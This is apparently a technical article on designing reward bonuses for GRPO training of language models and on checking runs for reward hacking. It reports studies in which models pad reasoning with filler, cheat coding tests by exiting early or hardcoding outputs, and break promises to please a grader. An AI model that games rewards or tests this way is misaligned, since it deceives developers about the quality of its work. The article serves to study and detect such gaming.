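The dominance condition changes as well. The range of each bonus no longer matters, but the size of the group does. In a group with both right and wrong answers, normalisation puts the right ones at least 2 ahead on a pass-or-fail correctness term. On any other term, the largest possible gap between two of $G$ completions is $\sqrt{2G}$, which occurs when those two are at opposite ends and the rest lie halfway between. With a weight of 1 on correctness, a correct answer therefore always ranks above a wrong one if

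$$\sum_k w_k < \sqrt{\frac{2}{G}}$$

The bonus weights must add up to less than 0.5 in groups of eight and less than 0.35 in groups of sixteen.

A gate keeps correct answers ranked above wrong ones at any positive weight, as long as no bonus is negative, because a wrong answer then never scores higher than a correct one on any term. But a gate can turn a bonus into another copy of the correctness reward. Programs A and C have the same length and both have a fence, so if the designer gates the brevity and fence bonuses, the normalised values of both bonuses are identical to those of the tests, and the total counts correctness three times and the hints once.

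*SLIC* (2026), a paper on circuit design, avoids this by comparing the performance of valid designs only with one another. The same method for code would compare type hints only among programs that pass. The weight on hints would still need to be small. If eight of sixteen programs pass and one of the eight lacks hints, equal weights on passing and hints would give that program −1.65, which is lower than the −1 each failed program gets.

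### Changing a weight during training

Phasing out a bonus makes sense if it teaches a habit that the correctness reward will maintain, such as putting the answer where the grader reads it. Under GRPO, however, if every answer in a group fails, gradually lowering the bonus's weight changes little until the weight is practically zero.

Wang saw this with the prediction bonus. In a run that gradually reduced the weight from 0.1, the weight was still about 0.068 when performance began to fall, and the run collapsed like the others. The only schedule that avoided the collapse removed the bonus completely during an early period of improvement. Once an agent had collapsed, none of the changes Wang tried restored its performance. A designer using GRPO should therefore remove the bonus in one step, before performance starts to fall. With GDPO's weights, or without the division, a gradual reduction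 does weaken the bonus.

A length penalty should follow the opposite schedule, because shortening is safer once the model can solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had their models summarise an image as a short list of facts and then answer a question from the list alone. The penalty for a long list started at zero and rose steadily over a warm-up period, so the model could learn to write a usable list before it had to write a short one. They also gated the reward, so a short list that led to a wrong answer received no reward.

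## Checking a run and a trained model for gaming

A reward function is ordinary code, so its designer can start looking for gaming before training by running it on handwritten answers.

### Scoring bad answers before training

Hugging Face shows how to test a TRL reward function by calling it directly on two short answers. A designer can do the same with an empty answer, a stub, a bare number and filler, plus a few good answers for comparison.

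*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) used the language model Kimi K2 to write 50 reward functions for GSM8K. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps of GRPO with each function in turn, always alongside the same three rewards for tags and for the answer. The best-scoring function gave 3 for at least three lines of reasoning, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none, whatever the lines contained. The table shows the total reward various answers would earn from all four functions.

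| Answer | Tags | Answer check | Lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three lines of working | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Correct, one line of working | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Three lines of filler, guess within 10% of the answer | 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 8.9 |
| Three lines of filler, wrong guess | 5 | −1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| One line of honest working, wrong answer | 5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Empty reasoning block, wrong guess | 5 | −1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
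| Correct solution without tags | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | −7.5 |
| Nothing, or only a number | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | −7.5 |

(The last two rows assume that the checker reads the answer only from its tags.)

On a problem that the model can't solve, filler scores 2 points more than an honest one-line attempt. If one of four failed attempts contains filler and the others have a single line, GRPO gives the filler an advantage of 1.73. The table also shows that a full solution without tags scores no more than an empty answer, so early training will mostly teach the model to use the tags. These scores show which answers would exploit the reward, but a model may never write them.

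Testing a reward function on good answers can also expose faults. Another of the 50 functions gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and 1 otherwise, to discourage the model from leaking the answer. This penalises ordinary solutions, because working out a problem usually means writing down the result. The trained model learned to keep the correct answer out of its reasoning and then guess. Its accuracy was 5.5%, against 43.8% for a model trained on the three fixed rewards alone.

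Some faults are plain bugs. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the dataset labels programming problems "code" but the reward function looks for the label "coding", so no program ever gets a reward. In another, the pattern that extracts a boxed answer stops at the first closing brace, so it cuts `\frac{1}{2}` down to `\frac{1` and marks a correct answer wrong. During training, either bug could make the model appear to ignore correctness and collect bonuses.

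A reward can pass this check and still fail in training. One function gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and smaller rewards for longer correct answers. None of the bad answers would have earned that bonus. Yet the trained model wrote almost no reasoning before giving an arbitrary number. A program could extract an answer from 99.3% of its outputs, but 1,270 of its 1,319 answers were wrong.

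### Reading the training curves

TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function separately, so you can see which term is driving the total. The table lists the most useful metrics.

| What TRL logs | Pattern that suggests gaming | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each reward function | A bonus rises while correctness stays flat or falls | The model learns the layout first, or the correctness check has a bug |
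| Standard deviation of each function | A bonus has a high mean and almost no spread | Every good answer should have the feature |
| Mean and minimum length | A sudden fall towards stubs or guesses | The model has stopped repeating itself, or the batch has easier problems |
| Share of completions cut off at the token limit | A rise while correctness stays flat, as the model pads its answers | Harder problems that need more room |
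| Share of samples whose group has no variation in reward | A rise while correctness is low, as the model repeats one gamed answer | The model fails in the same way on hard problems |
| Entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each next token | A fall as answers converge on a template | The model has become surer of correct solutions |

None of these patterns is conclusive. Correctness dipped early in the GDPO experiments while the model learned to write short answers, then recovered. A rise in correctness can also mislead, because under a strict extractor the score goes up when the model learns the tags. To separate learning the tags from getting more answers right, a designer can log a second accuracy score from a more tolerant extractor that doesn't affect the reward. TRL passes each reward function a tool called `log_metric` for plotting extra metrics like this.

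Hugging Face explains the share of samples without reward variation as a sign that all the answers to a prompt are correct or all are incorrect. This works if correctness is the only reward, but with a brevity bonus, failed answers of different lengths earn different rewards, so the logged share can be close to zero even when every answer fails. The designer should therefore group the correctness scores by prompt and separately log the share of groups whose scores are all the same. TRL's standard deviation for the total reward doesn't help, because TRL computes it over the whole batch and not within each group.

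Average length can also fall for a harmless reason. If a fifth of completions run to a limit of 4,000 tokens and the rest average 500, the overall mean is 1,200. If the model then learns to finish the truncated answers in 500 tokens, the mean falls by 58%, although its other answers are as long as before. TRL separately logs the mean length of completions that ended before the limit, which in this case would stay at 500.

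TRL logs the KL divergence only when the KL penalty is switched on, so a run with the default settings has no curve showing how far the model has drifted from its starting point. But TRL can keep a table of completions, and a reward function can add columns to it with `log_extra`. Hugging Face's example puts the extracted answer next to the true one, so a reader can see whether the model or the extractor failed.

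The prompts change from batch to batch, so the designer should also test the model regularly on a fixed set of problems. These tests should start early because accuracy can collapse as quickly as it did in the format-only testbed run.

### Testing on independent measures

After training, a designer needs independent measures of quality. Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation shows how much these measures can change the result. It compares ten ways of improving generated code on four models, giving each method the same number of model calls per problem.

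Kadam compared an analyser loop with best-of-n sampling as the baseline. In the baseline, the model writes several programs, and a script discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt. It then keeps the program with the fewest faults reported by analysers such as Pylint and Bandit, weighted by importance. The analyser loop shows the model the reported faults and asks for a revision, which is kept only if it passes the example tests and has fewer reported faults. Kadam also trained two Gemma models using GRPO, with a reward for programs that passed the tests and had no reported faults. This reward is close to a linter bonus.

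The table gives results for the two Gemma models. Every method except the single program used four calls, and the GRPO model also kept the best of its four programs. Complexity is the average amount of branching and nesting per function. The judge is another language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model and method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge's score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, single program | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
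| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B, single program | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| Best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| Analyser loop | 10.8 | 9.4 | 3.84 |
| GRPO, best of four | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

The analyser loop's code had roughly half as many issues as best-of-four's, but the judge rated it 0.17 to 0.54 points lower on all four models. GRPO also reduced the issues substantially. On the other two measures in the table, its only clear gain over best-of-four was a judge's score 0.17 points higher on the smaller Gemma. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the smaller Gemma solved more problems with GRPO than with best-of-four, but the larger one solved fewer. With GRPO, the larger Gemma scored higher on two tests of running speed, though not on a third that counts processor instructions.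 Neither method clearly beat best-of-four on tests that check whether code both works and resists attack.

The issue counts came from SonarQube, which takes in reports from the same analysers that drove the loop and the GRPO reward. These counts alone would suggest that the loop produced by far the best code. The judge preferred the loop's code to a single attempt on three of the four models, so the other measures don't show that the loop made the code worse. Human raters found no clear difference between any method and best-of-n. The evidence suggests that most of the measured improvement was specific to the analysers.

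**A falling score does not always mean damage.** Before training, the larger Gemma solved 96.1% of HumanEval+ problems with a single program. After GRPO, it solved 88.3%, even with four attempts to choose from. On contests held after the models' training data ended, it scored 27.7% before GRPO and 28.1% after. Kadam suggests that the original model may have seen HumanEval+ problems before, or that its score was so high that it had little room to rise. A designer who sees a score fall on a familiar benchmark should therefore test on recent problems before blaming the bonus.

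Quality scores can also mislead when they include failed programs, which may look tidy because they are short. Scoring only the programs that pass avoids this, but it can favour a weaker model that passes only the easy problems, where clean code is easier to write. Reporting both scores makes either distortion easier to spot.

### Why a judge model may share the bias

Language models are biased towards some styles, so a judge model can favour the same features that a bonus rewards. Kadam's review cites studies in which judges favoured longer answers, and in which they changed their scores after someone renamed variables or added comments. In another study, models' readability scores for Python code had a correlation of only 0.02 with human ratings.

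A judge biased towards comments would make a comment bonus look useful even if the model had learned to write useless comments, and one biased towards long answers would make a brevity bonus look worse than it is. Kadam reduced the problem by correcting the judge's scores for length, adding a second judge from another company and collecting human ratings. The main judge's ranking agreed fairly well with Kadam's own ratings (rank correlation 0.79).

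When the bonus is for something other than comments, a designer can delete the comments from both programs before the judge compares them. To check whether the comments themselves are useful, people need to read at least a sample of them.

### Retraining without each bonus

An independent measure can show that a model got better or worse, but finding out whether a particular bonus was responsible takes another training run, with that bonus removed and everything else kept the same. If the feature the bonus rewarded becomes less common and quality on the independent measure stays the same or improves, the bonus was probably encouraging the feature without improving quality.

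Chance can produce the same pattern. In the GSM8K search, the researchers trained one combination of rewards with three random seeds, and accuracy was 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7%. A 2-point difference between two single runs would therefore mean little. Each trial took 40 to 50 minutes on one graphics card, so testing four bonuses with three seeds each, plus three runs with the full reward, would take 10 to 13 hours. Larger models would take much longer.

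Overlapping bonuses, such as those for tags in Brown's script, can hide each other's effects. Removing any one of them may change nothing, so the designer should also try removing them all together.

The last check is to read the answers that earn the largest bonuses, particularly the wrong ones. Comments that repeat the code, signatures full of `Any` and the same filler sentence in unrelated answers are signs of gaming. The starting model may have written some of these too, so the reader needs its answers for comparison. A random sample from the trained model is also useful, since the answers with the largest bonuses are the most extreme.

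### An audit of the line-counting bonus

The researchers who ran the GSM8K search audited the model they trained with the line-counting bonus, because padding was an obvious way to game it. Over the 1,319 test problems, the model wrote a mean of 6.13 lines of reasoning and a median of 6. The 10th percentile was 3 lines and the 90th was 10.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lines of reasoning | 6.47 | 5.51 |
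| Share of lines with arithmetic | 63% | 51% |

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest the model was simply padding its answers with extra lines. The paper argues that padding would make wrong answers have about as many lines as correct ones, or more. The median number of lines is also evidence against the crudest kind of padding, since a model that had learned only to fill three lines would usually stop at three.

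The comparison between correct and wrong answers is less convincing. A model could do real working on problems it can solve and pad its answers to the rest, where the scores before training suggested that padding would increase the reward. Its wrong answers would then contain less arithmetic, as they do here. They might also contain less because the model misunderstood the problem and left out steps. The arithmetic count can't distinguish these explanations because it includes any two numbers joined by an operator, whether or not the calculation is relevant or correct.

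The audit also gives no baseline line counts for the model before training or for the one trained without the bonus. If those models already wrote about six lines, there was little for the bonus to change. The researchers say the audit can't rule out subtler hacks.

Their other results do suggest that the bonus helped. Accuracy was 64.9% with it and 43.8% with only the three fixed rewards, a much larger gap than between seeds. Part of the gap may come from formatting, since the accuracy score counts only answers inside the tags. The model trained with the line-counting bonus scored 66.9% with a more flexible extractor, but the researchers give no matching figure for the model without the bonus. They also chose the reward by its score on the same test problems, which slightly inflates the result. A fuller audit would score both models with the flexible extractor on new problems, then have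 someone mark which lines of reasoning each answer used.

### Using a model to look for gaming

A designer with thousands of answers to read may ask a language model to find the suspicious ones. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 records of coding sessions. About half contain no gaming, and the rest cover 54 kinds of it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions on request, and three software engineers reviewed them.

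GPT-5.2, the best detector, had an F1 score of 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several to compare. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed a great many cases. These tests date from January 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

Detectors had the most trouble with the kind of gaming that a style bonus would encourage. Deshpande and colleagues checked whether detectors that correctly flagged a session had also described the right kind of gaming. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for tricks such as altering tests, but between 0 and 0.4 for a group of subtler categories that included style manipulation. Repeated runs of the same model also agreed less often about style.

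The definitions may explain part of the difficulty. TRACE's style category includes comment flooding (more lines of comments than of code), long but empty documentation, and type-hint gaming. It defines the last as adding complex type hints without checking the types when the program runs. Ordinary Python code often does the same, so a detector might reasonably not flag it. The detectors' prompt also gave examples about tests, fixed outputs and the software environment, but none about style. A designer who knows which features earned a bonus can name them in the prompt, which should make detection easier.

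Comparing sessions helped most when the majority were clean, and detectors identified the type of gaming better as the share of clean sessions rose from 25% to 90%. Late in a bad run, every completion in a group may contain the same padding, so none stands out. Mixing in answers from the starting model would give the detector something to compare them with.

### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

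A useless comment does little harm by itself. It would matter more if learning to write one made a model more likely to cheat elsewhere, and some experiments with more deliberate gaming have found similar effects.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on examples of gaming in harmless tasks later misbehaved more generally. According to Deshpande and colleagues, some of the examples involve gaming style, which makes the paper relevant to heuristic bonuses. But a model that imitates examples of gaming may learn something different from one that gradually picks up a habit because a reward favours it.

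In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made wrong so that honest solutions would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the program. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of 24 training steps. It also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as one that gave it the chance to frame a colleague for breaking the rules. In the runs where it never learned to cheat, it did not become more likely to misbehave in those scenarios.

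The effect depended on how the prompt presented the cheating. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no benefit from such prompts. If their own result holds, rewarding a feature the prompt requests, such as tags or type hints, should be less risky, because the model earns the bonus by following instructions. Empty reasoning and false type hints are closer to cheating, since the prompt doesn't ask for them.

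Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a more general tendency to do whatever the grader seems to reward. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, and the other copy read the reverse. The styles had no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had read the grader preferred, the model was seeking reward.

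They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In another test, the documents were about honesty, and the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
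|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b before and after training it to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that a model can learn to treat style as a way of pleasing a grader, but not that a small type-hint bonus would teach this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reliably earn reward without any idea of a grader, and a model that writes type hints everywhere may just have acquired a habit. The models in these studies were also far larger than those in most experiments on bonuses, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the three studies trained a model on a style bonus alone and then looked for wider effects.

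A designer can check whether a habit learned from a bonus overrides instructions. For example, the designer could ask a model trained with a comment bonus for code without comments, or a model trained with a format bonus for an answer in plain prose. Small models often ignore such requests anyway, so the result is informative only if it is compared with the same test on a model trained without the bonus.
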